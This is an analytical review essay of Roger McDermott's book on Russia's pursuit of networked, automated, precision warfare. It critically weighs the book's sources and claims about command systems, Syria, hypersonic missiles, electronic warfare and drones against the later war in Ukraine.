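# Roger McDermott's "Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace"

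## The book, its argument and its sources

Roger N. McDermott's *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace* (2022) is about Russia's attempt to replace the mass army it inherited from the Soviet Union with a smaller force built on information, precision weapons and automated command. It has seven chapters and about 470 pages. McDermott wrote most of it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so most of its judgments about Russian strength predate the largest test of that strength so far.

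McDermott is a senior fellow in Eurasian military studies at the Jamestown Foundation, which published the book, and a visiting senior research fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. Lieutenant Colonel J. Alexander Ippoliti, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, adds that McDermott is an assistant editor of the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies* and wrote an earlier book, *The Reform of Russia's Conventional Armed Forces* (2011).

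William Geimer founded the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, in 1984. In its early years it worked with defectors from the Soviet bloc, including Arkady Shevchenko, a former UN under-secretary-general. Its stated mission is to inform policymakers, without political bias, about societies that restrict information. But the foundation also says it contributed directly to the fall of Communism, so it does take a side, and McDermott addresses his chapter on decision-making to NATO's defense planners. These facts help explain why he dwells on what Russia might become able to do to NATO, though they don't make his reading of Russian sources wrong.

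### From a series of papers to a book

The Jamestown Foundation set up the work as a "special project". McDermott would lead a series of papers for readers in military policy, and the foundation would then collect them in one volume. The planned subjects included precision strike, electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radios, radars and navigation, and protecting one's own), and "AI and robotics". The finished book has no chapter mainly about AI and robotics, but McDermott discusses them in chapters on other subjects.

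The series opened with the Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*. *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* came next. McDermott cannot have finished it before January 2021, because he describes a change to the military districts that took effect that month. *Russia's Entry to Sixth-Generation Warfare*, about Syria, was published on 29 May 2021, and *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* on 29 October. *The Role of Hypersonic Weapons in Russian Military Strategy* followed on 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion. *Russia's UAVs and UCAVs*, about drones, came out during the war, on 23 March 2022, as did *Electronic Warfare in Contemporary Russian Military Thought*, on 27 June. McDermott says, though, that his talks with Russian colleagues stayed useful only until the day the invasion began.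 The bookseller Pen & Sword gives 25 August 2022 as the paperback's publication date.

The book follows a different order, according to the chapter list from its distributor, Lynne Rienner Publishers. It starts with military theory, then covers decision-making, the networked force and the Syrian campaign. The last three chapters each cover one kind of equipment: hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and drones.

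McDermott had held the central idea for more than a decade. Around 2010 he wrote *Russian Perspectives on Network-Centric Warfare* for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, and in its subtitle he called such warfare the key aim of the reform under Anatoliy Serdyukov, then defense minister. His closest collaborator is Charles K. Bartles, an analyst at the same office and a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. Their *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) covers much of the same material as the book's second chapter. Bartles also commented on drafts of the book, helped make many of its graphics, and wrote the foreword and the cover endorsement, so his endorsement probably deserves a little less weight.

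### One target, found and struck

The vocabulary is heavy, but most of it describes a single chain of events. Suppose a drone crew sees an enemy howitzer battery setting up behind a wood. In an army that works by paper and voice radio, the crew reads out the position and a duty officer marks it on a map. The commander picks a unit to fire, and a staff officer writes an order and reads it to the gun crew over another radio. If this takes forty minutes and the howitzers leave after ten, the shells fall on an empty field.

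Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to make decisions and direct forces. In this example, it covers everything between the drone crew and the guns. An automated command system is the set of computers and communications that speeds up this process. The drone's coordinates appear on the commander's screen, and software works out which guns are in range and drafts the order. Once the commander approves the order, the system sends it to the guns as data. The system is called "automated" even though, in this example, a person still chooses whether to fire and at what.

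Network-centric warfare connects every drone, radar, headquarters and gun in a force to one data network, so that any sensor that finds a target can pass its location to the weapon best placed to hit it. The purpose is to act faster than the enemy. A Russian definition that McDermott quotes similarly describes a network "linking sensors (data sources), decision makers and assets". The Western label for the systems that such a network joins is C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

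When a drone, a command post and guns are linked to destroy a target, Russian officers call them a reconnaissance-fire complex. If the chain ends in a long-range precision weapon, they call it a reconnaissance-strike complex. McDermott warns that Russian has no exact equivalent of "network-centric warfare", and that Russian experts used the phrase first of all for American and NATO forces. So when he calls a Russian development network-centric, he is often applying a Western name to something its designers thought of differently.

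### The thesis

Counter-insurgency in Chechnya began to persuade Russia's leaders that an army designed for the Cold War was of little use to them. In the early 2000s, McDermott writes, Russian headquarters could not pass digital communications down the chain of command and had to work on paper. He calls the five-day war with Georgia in August 2008 "pivotal" because the leadership then turned away from mass mobilization and toward a force that would use information to fight faster. But Bartles points out in the foreword that planners had conceived this reform well before the war, and that the army's poor performance in Georgia probably weakened resistance to it inside the institution.

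The reform first changed the military's structure. It cut the number of stages in passing down an order from sixteen to five and merged the military districts into four. In wartime, each district would become a joint command whose commander controlled nearly all the forces in the area. Equipment was to follow, from digital radios to precision missiles. McDermott thinks all these changes had one purpose, to let Russia decide and act before its adversary could. He thinks the missiles were also meant to make Russia less dependent on its nuclear weapons.

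McDermott gives three reasons for Moscow's interest in networked warfare. Russia's planners feared networked NATO forces to the west, watched China build a similar capability to the east, and knew their own technology lagged. The idea was partly Soviet. In the 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov argued that computers and precision weapons would make wars between states short and intense, with no time to mobilize reserves. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, borrowed from such Soviet writing, and Russian officers later studied how the Americans had developed it. The late Major General Vladimir Slipchenko's theory of sixth-generation warfare, in which long-range conventional precision weapons and information decide the outcome, belongs to the same line of thought.

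At first, network-centric warfare served partly as a slogan to spur action. McDermott reports that Vitaly Shlykov, a retired colonel known as the father of the reform, said in October 2010 that senior officers and politicians did not understand the concept very well, but understood it well enough to "light a fire under" the defense industry. McDermott believes that it later grew into a real program.

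The last part of McDermott's thesis is that Washington and NATO underestimated the rebuilding of Russia's conventional power because they were used to thinking of the Russian army as weak. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western policymakers gave most of their attention to "gray zone" operations, meaning pressure short of open war. McDermott thought this focus distracted them from the conventional rebuilding. By the time the book appeared, commentators were complaining that the West had overestimated Russia, and Bartles used much of the foreword to argue that it was too early to judge.

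McDermott makes two claims. The first is that Russia's leaders wanted to trade numbers for information, speed and precision, and reorganized their forces to do it. The second is that the West was underrating how far they had got. Decrees, budgets and articles by officers can establish the first claim fairly well, but the second needs evidence of what units could do. McDermott is also less certain about the second claim in his text than in his summaries. In his opening paper, he describes Russia's forces as "confidently entering the high-tech battlespace", but then lists a shortage of advanced micro-components, trouble designing an integrated automated command system, poor integration between forces, and a military culture that leaves little initiative to junior leaders.

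The chapters began as separate papers, so they do not always agree. In the first, McDermott writes that Russia tried out its reconnaissance-fire system during operations in Ukraine and Syria. He calls this system, an extension of the reconnaissance-fire complex, "a network-centric capability". In the second, he writes that the intervention in Ukraine "revealed little that was network-centric in essence". Both passages concern the fighting that began in 2014. He may mean that there were only a few trials, but he does not say so.

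### What the evidence can bear

The Jamestown Foundation advertises the book as "rooted in primary Russian-language sources", and the notes confirm this. The most important source is *Voyennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the General Staff's journal of military theory, where senior officers and military academics write for one another. McDermott also uses the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, the defense press, news agencies, presidential decrees and interviews with commanders. The book's main value to English-speaking readers is access to this material, which few of them could find, let alone read.

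McDermott's notes also cite video calls with retired Russian officers in November and December 2020, and a conversation with military specialists in Moscow in September 2021. He names none of them, and says the reason is obvious given the war. Readers therefore cannot tell how senior these people were or how recently they had served. In the chapter on decision-making, he uses the calls only for modest points about vocabulary, such as that Russian officers do not use the American term "military decision-making process" for their own procedures, which a retired officer should know. Older interviews, from December 2016, provide much weaker evidence for a forecast that networked capability would keep improving as long as the money lasted.

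McDermott acknowledges that he had no access to current Russian military regulations, which are secret, so he deduced how commanders reach decisions from command structures, exercises and published writing. In the preface, he says the book offers neither a comprehensive analysis of Russian conventional capability, for which he directs readers to other books, nor an assessment of the "military balance". He recalls a meeting in Moscow in May 2011 at which a leading Russian general told foreign experts that "we ourselves don't fully understand even our own structures."

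McDermott does not always keep to those limits. He opens the chapter on decision-making by crediting the reform with "a credible and potent set of military capabilities", and later judges that Russia's ground forces are likely to have a long-term advantage in training over American and NATO troops. His sources cannot support these judgments about overall capability and the military balance.

An article in *Voyennaya Mysl* is good evidence of what officers were debating and what their superiors allowed into print, but poor evidence that any brigade could do what the article describes. McDermott cites the Norwegian researcher Tor Bukkvoll, who found that most Russian military theorists do not refer to foreign work and warned of groupthink. An author who relies on the same journals risks picking up the same blind spots. Complaints deserve more trust than promises. For example, Major General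 I. A. Fedotov, a researcher at a General Staff center, had little to gain by inventing a problem when he wrote in 2016 that the services still ran separate chains of command.

Statements by manufacturers and officials need the most caution because they record what someone promised or wanted an adversary to believe. McDermott repeats the claim that new hypersonic cruise missiles can get through any air defense, but qualifies it with "reportedly". He also recognizes the incentives, noting that the military used the apparent progress in networked warfare to argue for continued high spending. Exercises are better evidence because real units have to move and communicate, but the organizers write the scenario, and combat is the only test in which an enemy tries to make the system fail.

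The chapter on decision-making is weakest in its evidence for the Russian process. McDermott cites an Army field manual for the seven steps by which a US Army staff turns a mission into orders, but he credits his full-page flow chart of the Russian counterpart to a user of the blogging site LiveJournal. His note gives the blog's name, its address and the date he opened it, but not who drew the chart, from what document, or when. The chart may well be a faithful copy of a training aid. Russian military blogs were often informative, and Bartles counts them among the valuable sources that stopped publishing after the invasion, when open discussion could bring a prison sentence. But because the regulations are secret, neither McDermott nor his readers could check whether the chart is accurate.

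The text beside the chart has a similar problem. McDermott lists four ways in which Russian commanders differ from Western ones, including that they wait for as much information as possible before planning and that the system assumes a strong commander with a weak staff. He takes this from Western officers who served alongside Russians on peace operations in the Balkans. The article he cites dates from 2003, five years before the reform that, according to the chapter's title, brought a revolution in Russian decision-making.

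## Automated command: what officials, manufacturers and exercises reported

Russia had to shorten its chain of command before software could speed up orders. In June 2010 it set a target of forming four joint strategic commands by 1 December: West, headquartered in St. Petersburg; South, in Rostov-on-Don; Central, in Yekaterinburg; and East, in Khabarovsk. These were the four merged military districts in their wartime role, and their commanders also had authority over ships and the armed units of other ministries.

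The reform took operational control away from the chiefs of the services and gave it to these commanders. The Western command, for instance, absorbed the old Moscow and Leningrad districts along with the Baltic and Northern Fleets. The General Staff kept the strategic missile troops, the airborne troops and the special forces of military intelligence. McDermott repeats Bartles's claim that the General Staff plans operations but has no operational control over forces, which is hard to reconcile with those exceptions. In January 2021 the Northern Fleet became a separate military district, and its admiral also took charge of the land forces around Murmansk and Arkhangelsk.

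McDermott writes that the number of stages in passing down an order fell from sixteen to five, but he gives no source and does not list the stages. A stage could be a headquarters, a signature or a retyped document. He also reports no measurement of the time saved. If every stage took equally long, orders would arrive in less than a third of the old time. Some shortening is easy to believe, since removing the service chiefs from the chain also removes their headquarters.

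The top of the chain of command changed less. In December 2017 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, described how it worked during the Syrian campaign. He reported to the defense minister every morning and evening, and the minister reported to Putin. Once or twice a week the minister also took documents, maps and video to Putin in person. Gerasimov said Putin identified the targets and set the objectives. McDermott calls this system "top heavy", expects it to stay that way, and says decisions slow down mainly at the strategic level. *Brass tacks*, published after the invasion by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly blames the Kremlin for over-centralizing military decisions.

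Russia created the National Defense Management Center to address a different problem, which officers call stovepiping, where each service passes information up and down its own chain and shares little with the others. The Center went on duty in Moscow on 1 December 2014, although the book's third chapter puts its founding in 2016. It is meant to link the political leadership, the General Staff, the defense ministry and the joint commands in real time, down to temporary field headquarters. McDermott considers it unfinished and thinks it will probably have full links to the lower command centers by 2027. For that date he cites a 2016 *Voyennaya Mysl* article whose title is about modeling the cognitive sphere of reconnaissance targets. The article may mention the Center in passing, but it is safer to treat the date as his own estimate.

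### From a report to a target

The Center serves generals and ministers, while YeSU TZ, the Unified System for Command and Control at the Tactical Level, serves combat troops, from a single soldier up to a division. The book describes the system through a list of tasks from Sozvezdiye, the Voronezh company that leads the work, and an account by Petr Nikolayev, a Moscow military analyst. Together, they give roughly this sequence.

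1. Soldiers, vehicles and reconnaissance units send in reports, and the system stores them and works out where its own side's vehicles are.
2. It plots friendly and enemy troops on an electronic map, and exchanges the data with higher, lower and neighboring headquarters.
3. Software does the staff's calculations and models how both sides might act under each decision open to the commander.
4. The commander decides, and the system helps the staff turn the decision into a plan.
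5. The system sends the orders to subordinate units as data.
6. It assigns targets to weapons and passes on the coordinates in near real time.

Sozvezdiye says that all of this should keep working under fire, under jamming and during attacks on the data. The third step comes closest to automating the commander's thinking. General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, said in March 2010 that software would pick out the best options, choose the weapons and estimate the effect of an attack. He added that the commanding officer "still has the final say".

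### Two decades of trials

The Soviet government ordered an automated command system for its front-line forces in 1964, but the army received parts of one, called Manevr, only in the late 1980s. Putin approved the concept of YeSU TZ in August 2000. More than 50 enterprises took part, and Sozvezdiye, a group of 17 enterprises with about 5,500 employees, coordinated them. Factories had previously delivered their equipment under separate plans. Nikolayev blames the later delays on the system's complexity and on components already overdue from earlier decades. McDermott puts more of the blame on the defense ministry, which he says failed to coordinate with senior officers and industry. Long delays also occurred outside Russia. The US Defense Department launched its Future Combat Systems program in 2003 and later phased it out after technical trouble.

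The war with Georgia made the project more urgent, because the General Staff concluded that its command and communications had worked badly there. From 2009 the army tested the new system in repeated exercises. Makarov expected to solve the problems of networked command in "two to three years", but every trial revealed new faults. In brigade tests in 2010, officers and soldiers complained that their laptop and hand-held screens were too crowded with icons and complicated tools. Others doubted that the system would survive against a technically advanced enemy.

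The project nearly ended after Kavkaz 2012, a large exercise in southern Russia. A report to the General Staff listed more than 200 defects in the prototype, and the General Staff's leaders recommended that the ministry terminate the contract. Dmitry Rogozin, then a senior member of the government, saved it on modified terms and set a timetable for repairs. Evaluators attributed 160 of the defects to human error. McDermott does not identify the evaluators, and for these details he cites talks with unnamed Russian specialists in December 2018, six years after the exercise. The finding favored the manufacturer because it blamed users rather than equipment for up to four-fifths of the defects. Some of those errors may have been caused by the cluttered screen, which had drawn complaints in 2010.

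The ministry changed its training after 2012, but a diagram that a Russian defense weekly printed in September 2015 implies that the attempt to build one fully integrated system had failed. The diagram includes proposed dates for fixing this.

The ministry and the General Staff declared the next exercise, Kavkaz 2016, a success. Major General Aleksandr Galgash, the signals chief, reported similar progress in digital communications. The General Staff's approval deserves some weight, because four years earlier it had been ready to cancel the project. But McDermott gives no criteria for success and no defect count for 2016 to compare with the one for 2012. He is also inconsistent about how much the exercise showed. Early in his third chapter he writes that it proved the technology worked and that the troops were well enough trained, but near the end he says only that "some, if not all," of the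 technical problems may have gone.

Another exercise supports the cautious reading. In October 2018 Colonel General Aleksandr Dvornikov, who commanded the Southern Military District, said that troops had just fought on two opposing sides "for the first time in exercises of this level". If his statement covers the Kavkaz series, the automated system passed its 2016 test without a comparable live opponent trying to outpace it.

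### The 75-minute cycle

The performance figures come from an article that Nikolayev published in December 2020. YeSU TZ is supposed to cut the command cycles for both troops and weapons to a third of their length without automation. Data on the enemy should be five times as current, and data on friendly troops three times as current. Each of the following time limits should be met with a probability of 0.95. A headquarters should collect and map its data within 10 minutes, reach a decision and plot it within 60 minutes, and set tasks for its subordinates within 5 minutes. Processing a combat report should take no more than 5 minutes, and finding the position of one's own vehicles no more than 1 minute.

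Suppose a headquarters maps the data, decides and sets the tasks, one after another. The limits add up to 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 minutes. If each step meets its limit 95% of the time and the three are independent, all three do so in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. Real steps would probably not be independent, since jamming that delays the map would tend to delay the orders too. Late steps would then tend to occur in the same cases, so the share of cases with no late step would be somewhat higher, though it could not exceed 95%.

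These figures come from the system's promoters, and no independent trial supports them. McDermott does not give the size of the headquarters, the number of runs or whether anyone was jamming the radios. He also states no baseline for the threefold improvement. If it applied to the whole sequence, the old process took three hours and 45 minutes, which is believable for a staff working with paper maps but is only a guess. The 75 minutes are for a headquarters deciding how to fight a battle. The article gives no time in minutes for the quicker task of getting a gun to fire at a target that a drone has found, only the claim about the weapons cycle.

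After reproducing a developer's specification, McDermott writes that automated command "dramatically increases the speed and efficiency" of Russian decisions in combat. He then quotes General Suvorov's eighteenth-century maxim that one minute can decide a battle, and says Russia has "finally" achieved such speed by bringing in high technology. This is the weakest step in the chapter, because nothing between the specification and this conclusion shows a brigade meeting the specified limits.

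### Separate systems and missing standards

A brigade with a fast internal network still has to exchange data with neighboring brigades and the aircraft overhead. In 2016 General Fedotov complained that the command structure made this difficult. The army had inherited that structure from a time when air and naval forces mostly supported a big land operation and planned their part from their own command posts. The Ground Forces were also divided internally, between combat units, specialist branches and different kinds of support. The joint commands had existed for more than five years by then, so Fedotov was in effect telling his colleagues that putting one commander over all the services had not integrated the staffs below.

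Command software also differs between branches. The airborne troops use Andromeda-D, which was designed for their needs, and the Ground Forces and naval infantry use other systems. The new Armata, Bumerang and Kurganets armored vehicles were to have their own command systems, which McDermott thinks could make integration even harder.

Engineers usually deal with this through interoperability standards, which are agreed rules that let separately built systems exchange and use data. In 2017, A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov pointed out in the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences that NATO had a document setting out such standards and Russia did not. As far as they could tell from open sources, nobody was working on a Russian one. Russia's official doctrines mentioned interoperability, but only at what Oleynikov and Chusov called "a declarative level".

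The argument starts from the unified information space, the planned common data environment for all services. It is pictured as a block with three dimensions: the services, the levels of command, and functions such as reconnaissance or weapons control. Every cell in the block must be able to exchange data with every other. In late 2016 the signals command spoke of 13 subsystems in the overall system. Linking every pair separately would take 78 purpose-built links, while with a common standard each subsystem would need to meet only one set of rules.

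Oleynikov and Chusov wrote that if no standards were on the way, Russia's forces would be unable to stand up to an enemy in network-centric warfare and might lose command and control. They also warned that the interfaces between systems would be the obvious targets for cyberattack. They were arguing for more work on standards and had reason to make the gap sound alarming, so their forecast should not be taken as a measurement. But the gap in standards can be checked in the documents, and they reported it in a journal that Russian generals read.

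### Commanders who wait

In the illustration, the decision takes 60 of the 75 minutes, and it depends more on people's habits than on network speed. American commanders start planning with their staff while information is still arriving, but McDermott reports that Russian commanders wait until they have all of it. He cites conversations with American officers and defense officials in November 2018 as well as the old article on the Balkans, so the observation does not rest only on the army before the reform. If Russian commanders still waited this way, the wait would come before the 60 minutes began, and faster software would shorten only the time after it.

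Better sensors and quicker reports could also have the opposite effect, by giving a commander who insists on a full picture that picture sooner. This depends on the network staying up. In a war between networked forces, both armies would attack each other's data. McDermott expects Russian commanders to suffer more from this than American ones, because some would have no training in making decisions without the missing information. Those who went ahead anyway would feel "partially blinded". He adds that Russia did not appear to practice for this in its large exercises.

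McDermott thinks the Russian command process is shorter and less formal than NATO's. It relies on a strong commander and a weak staff, so it can be quick and flexible when the commander is good. But YeSU TZ produces more data, options and calculations that someone has to check, which is difficult with a weak staff. McDermott recognizes that networked warfare also increases the need for officers who decide quickly and delegate, which he calls traditionally unfamiliar in the Russian system. The old system seldom produced such officers, and he reports no reform of officer training on the scale needed to change that.

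### Had decision-making been revolutionized?

McDermott ends his second chapter by saying that Russia's military "has revolutionized its decision-making process" and that this has made it "exponentially more combat capable" than the force that invaded Georgia in 2008. His case is strongest on the change since 2008, which was large. An army that had relied on paper now had joint commands, digital communications at all its fixed command posts and automated systems in some of its units, and work on the mobile posts was under way. Decrees and organization charts document the joint commands well.

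But a revolution in decision-making should change how commanders decide, and McDermott's own evidence on this points mostly to continuity. He gives no measurement to support "exponentially". On the page before that conclusion, he writes that only part of the force has the automated equipment, and in the third chapter he calls Russia's networked capability "limited, embryonic and evolving". That description fits his findings much better and is probably the better guide to his considered view. To his credit, nearly all the evidence for this objection comes from his own book.

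His forecasts were also cautious. He thought a new generation of command systems could be sufficiently integrated between 2027 and 2030. He used published information on how many brigade sets of YeSU TZ industry could deliver to estimate that, if deliveries were on time, around 40 percent of Ground Forces units might be on the network by 2030, thirty years after Putin approved the system. All of the elite units, such as the airborne troops and naval infantry, might also be on it by then. He suspected that the ministry did not want to connect the whole force.

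## Combat in Syria and Ukraine, and the verdict of reviewers

Russia first used long-range precision missiles in combat in Syria. On 7 October 2015, a week after the air campaign began, four ships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 Kalibr cruise missiles across Iran and Iraq at Islamic State positions. Bombers first launched the new Kh-101 cruise missile that November, and in December a submarine in the Mediterranean fired four Kalibrs. McDermott cites the Moscow military journalist Konstantin Bogdanov, who counted 100 cruise-missile strikes by the navy and 66 by long-range aircraft up to the end of 2017.

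Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, said in December 2017 that the air force had flown more than 34,000 sorties in Syria. There was about one cruise-missile strike for every 200 sorties, and the aircraft mostly dropped unguided bombs. McDermott acknowledges this, calling the precision strikes "merely a fragmentary feature" of the force Russia used there and pointing out that the enemy was far weaker than a modern army.

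The navy's salvos shrank from 26 missiles to 18 and then to four, and never again exceeded ten. McDermott thinks the navy was learning to rely on fewer missiles. He may be right, but he has no hit rates to support this. The defense ministry never said how many of the early missiles failed, and at least one Kh-101 came down in Iran, 750 kilometers from the Syrian border. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst McDermott quotes, thought the first salvo was mainly a demonstration for NATO, since aircraft already in Syria could have done the job. That would also explain its size, because a demonstration needs more missiles than a routine strike.

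Stocks may also have mattered. The manufacturer delivered 47 Kalibrs in the first half of 2016, while one Russian observer put the navy's minimum need at about 1,500. At that rate, building the stock would have taken 16 years, even if the navy fired none.

The book's best example of linked targeting dates from June 2017. According to the defense ministry, Russian forces watched the routes fighters were using to leave Raqqa for Hama province, and found large buildings that the fighters were using as command posts and arms depots. Two frigates and a submarine fired six Kalibrs at these sites, and bombers then attacked what was left. This was a reconnaissance-strike complex at work, but an easy test of one, because the targets did not move while staff officers planned the strike. McDermott lists moving targets and bad weather as persistent problems for Russian cruise missiles.

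Russia gave new reconnaissance and communications equipment to its air controllers with the Syrian army so that they could work with both aircraft and artillery. The chapter does not report how many strikes they directed or how long a strike took. Its only figure for speed comes from Gerasimov, who said in 2018 that preparation time for long-range precision weapons had fallen "by one and a half times". He presumably meant by a third, and he gave no baseline.

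### Accuracy without guided bombs

Russia had few guided bombs, so it put a computer called the SVP-24 in its aircraft. The computer compares the aircraft's position with the target's, allows for wind, speed and the shape of the bomb, and calculates when to release it. The bomb then falls unguided. The American equivalent, JDAM, is a kit that steers each bomb on the way down, and it costs more because every bomb needs one.

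Russian claims for the SVP-24's accuracy vary widely. Some reports gave a miss distance of four to seven meters from an altitude of five or six kilometers, while the newspaper *Izvestia* gave a few tens of meters. Igor Semenchenko, a retired air force general, said in 2015 that an Su-24M bomber with 12 to 16 bombs could destroy up to two targets in a sortie, which works out to at least six bombs per target. Two years later, he wrote of "one target–one missile (bomb)".

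Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, found that the SVP-24 brought only limited improvement because pilots had to stay above 4,000 meters to avoid ground fire. McDermott quotes Kofman and agrees that accuracy falls with height, but still concludes that the system "undoubtedly played a major part" in better targeting. He relies heavily on Russian officials, the military press and the manufacturer for this conclusion. He also says that crews used the system on over half of "more than 18,000" sorties flown by August 2018, but he earlier reports 34,000 sorties by December 2017 and does not explain the difference.

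A study by Ralph Shield in the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies* (2018), which McDermott also quotes, is better evidence. Shield used verified strike videos and interviews, including accounts from people under bombardment in Aleppo, who described the strikes as consistently accurate against identifiable targets. Russian bombing therefore probably improved on earlier wars, though Shield's evidence cannot show how much of the improvement came from the computer and how much from practice. Accurate strikes can still be unlawful, and Human Rights Watch accused Russia and Syria of war crimes in the bombing of Aleppo.

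### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The book concentrates on two that can carry conventional warheads. A MiG-31K aircraft launches the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile with a claimed range of 2,000 kilometers. Ships and submarines launch the Tsirkon, a cruise missile with a claimed range of 1,000 kilometers, although it reportedly flew only about 500 kilometers in tests against land targets.

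McDermott is mostly interested in why Russia wanted these missiles. In March 2019 Gerasimov described a "strategy of active defense" that included measures to "preemptively neutralize threats", then listed the new missiles. McDermott infers that Russia meant to use the conventional ones partly to strike first. Later articles by other officers support him, and together with Gerasimov's remarks they are good evidence of military thinking. One of the articles, from December 2021, discusses preemption and names both missiles.

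His statements about performance have held up less well. The chapter says that hypersonic missiles would strike targets while "easily overcoming enemy air defenses". In May 2023 Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal near Kyiv with an American-made Patriot system, and the US Defense Department confirmed it. A study of emerging technologies in the war by Harvard's Belfer Center describes Russia's "failed operationalization thus far" of hypersonic weapons. McDermott's reservations were sounder. He warned that Russia would struggle to find moving targets at long range, because it had too few suitable satellites and its main search aircraft, the propeller-driven Tu-142, was unfit for defended airspace.

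McDermott also wrote that the missiles were no evidence of "an aggressive or expansionist foreign and defense policy". Strictly, this is a claim about what a weapons program can prove, but it remained in the book when it was published six months after the invasion of Ukraine.

The chapter also describes an August 2021 trial in which the Northern Fleet tested the Tsirkon with a new naval automated command system. Two Tu-142 crews sent in the positions of a mock enemy's ships, and according to the defense ministry, the system identified the most important ones and "decided" how to destroy them. McDermott thinks the reports strongly implied a role for AI, but ordinary software can also rank targets by fixed rules and match them to weapons. He makes a similar inference about the Khibiny, an aircraft jammer that analyzes enemy signals and selects a response. In both cases, he has evidence of automation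 but not of how the software worked.

### Electronic warfare

On electronic warfare, McDermott interviewed Ukrainian specialists and former members of the international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine. They had little reason to praise Russian equipment, though a defeated army may overstate how capable its opponent's equipment was.

At Ilovaysk in August 2014, Russia arranged its jammers in rings. Those one to three kilometers from the fighting cut Ukrainian units' radio links. Others were 15 to 30 kilometers back, and the most powerful, along with a radar aircraft, operated at 60 to 240 kilometers. Operators also located Ukrainian units by their signals and passed the positions to the artillery. At Debaltseve in early 2015, they did the same using signals from soldiers' mobile phones.

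This was a working reconnaissance-fire complex, which is hard to reconcile with McDermott's remark that there was little networked fighting in this same war years before the full-scale invasion.

McDermott added comments on the 2022 invasion to the chapter on electronic warfare. He finds it "especially mystifying" that Russia did not use its advanced jammers at the start or use jamming consistently afterward. One reason he offers is that Moscow called the invasion a "special military operation" and fought it at peacetime strength. He also suggests that if the aim was to destroy a nation, advanced technology may not have been a priority.

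Neither explanation is very convincing. An invading army needs to cut its enemy's communications whatever it plans to do with the country, and Russia already owned the equipment. Both explanations also assume that the capability was ready and that someone chose not to use it. McDermott's own chapters on command suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the services had trouble working together, and badly coordinated jamming also blocks friendly radios. Once the front settled, Russian jamming became a serious obstacle to Ukrainian drones and satellite-guided weapons. His view that jamming would be central to modern war has held up, even though the invasion began badly.

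### Drones

The book's last chapter, on drones, is subtitled "ISR and Future Strike Capabilities", where ISR means intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. This fairly describes Russia's position before 2022, when it used drones mainly to find targets and drone strikes were largely a plan.

The other chapters show the same pattern. Bogdanov reported that Russia actively used drones in Syria, alongside the new equipment for air controllers. In eastern Ukraine, Ukrainian troops shot down Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones, and Russia jammed the data links of Ukrainian drones. The naval command system tested in 2021 could receive data from drones. Lieutenant General Yury Lastochkin, head of the electronic warfare troops, wanted drones to carry small jamming modules into enemy territory. But large drones were still scarce, and McDermott doubted that they would survive against good air defenses.

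Two researchers at a General Staff center, Mikhail Stepshin and Andrei Anikonov, went further in December 2021. They were right to predict the "massive use" of unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance, strikes and electronic warfare, and to think drones would help break through air defenses. They also expected wars to last "from several hours to several days".

In the autumn of 2022, Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed Shahed drones, which fly to a set location and explode. It later built large numbers of them itself. At the front, both armies began using small drones that a pilot steers into the target through a camera. These are cheap enough to use against a single vehicle or soldier. When jamming cut the radio links, Russian units began controlling some of them through fiber-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Both sides have also fitted some drones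 with image-recognition software that can keep them on target if the pilot loses contact near the end of the flight.

In the example of the howitzers behind a wood, an explosive drone shortens the chain because the crew that finds the howitzers can also attack them. The idea behind the reconnaissance-fire complex therefore did well in Ukraine. But this is weak evidence of whether the planned command system worked, because a crew with its own explosive drones does not need a network running from the individual soldier up to the division.

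### Information in place of numbers

In September 2022, seven months into the war, Putin ordered a partial mobilization, and Shoigu said it would call up 300,000 reservists. The leadership had returned to relying on mobilized reservists, a method McDermott describes it as moving away from since 2008.

According to a Belfer Center study, conventional force and a lack of air superiority (enough control of the sky to fly missions without prohibitive losses) have defined the war in Ukraine. The study argues that emerging technology has mainly prolonged the war for Russia, because it has created a "transparent battlefield" where each side can see much of what the other does. It also warns NATO that Russia can counter advanced weapons with simple, low-tech measures.

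Slipchenko's theory of sixth-generation warfare was partly right. He predicted that sensors and precision weapons would make large groups of troops easy targets, and on a transparent battlefield they do. But he also expected long-range strikes to decide a war without a conventional ground force, which assumes that one side can see and strike much better than the other. When both sides can see and strike well, neither can easily gather enough troops to break through, and the war becomes longer and depends more on numbers.

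### Ippoliti on air superiority

Ippoliti, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, praises the research and says the book fills a gap in Western writing. His main criticism is that McDermott and the Russian theorists he quotes treat airpower as a way to deliver precision weapons and don't discuss the need for air superiority. Ippoliti thinks the lack of air superiority explains much of Russia's failure, because without it Russia could not fight the war it had planned and ended up in a war of attrition on the ground.

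The criticism is fair, and the book contains evidence for it. McDermott quotes a journalist who wrote that Moscow chose an air campaign in Syria partly because it believed the Islamists had no air defense systems. Russia therefore controlled the air from the start, and the campaign did not test whether it could win that control. McDermott also records that in the earlier war with Georgia, Russia began to suppress Georgian air defenses only after losing five aircraft. This was a warning, but he treats it as a point about jamming and does not ask what it meant for a larger war.

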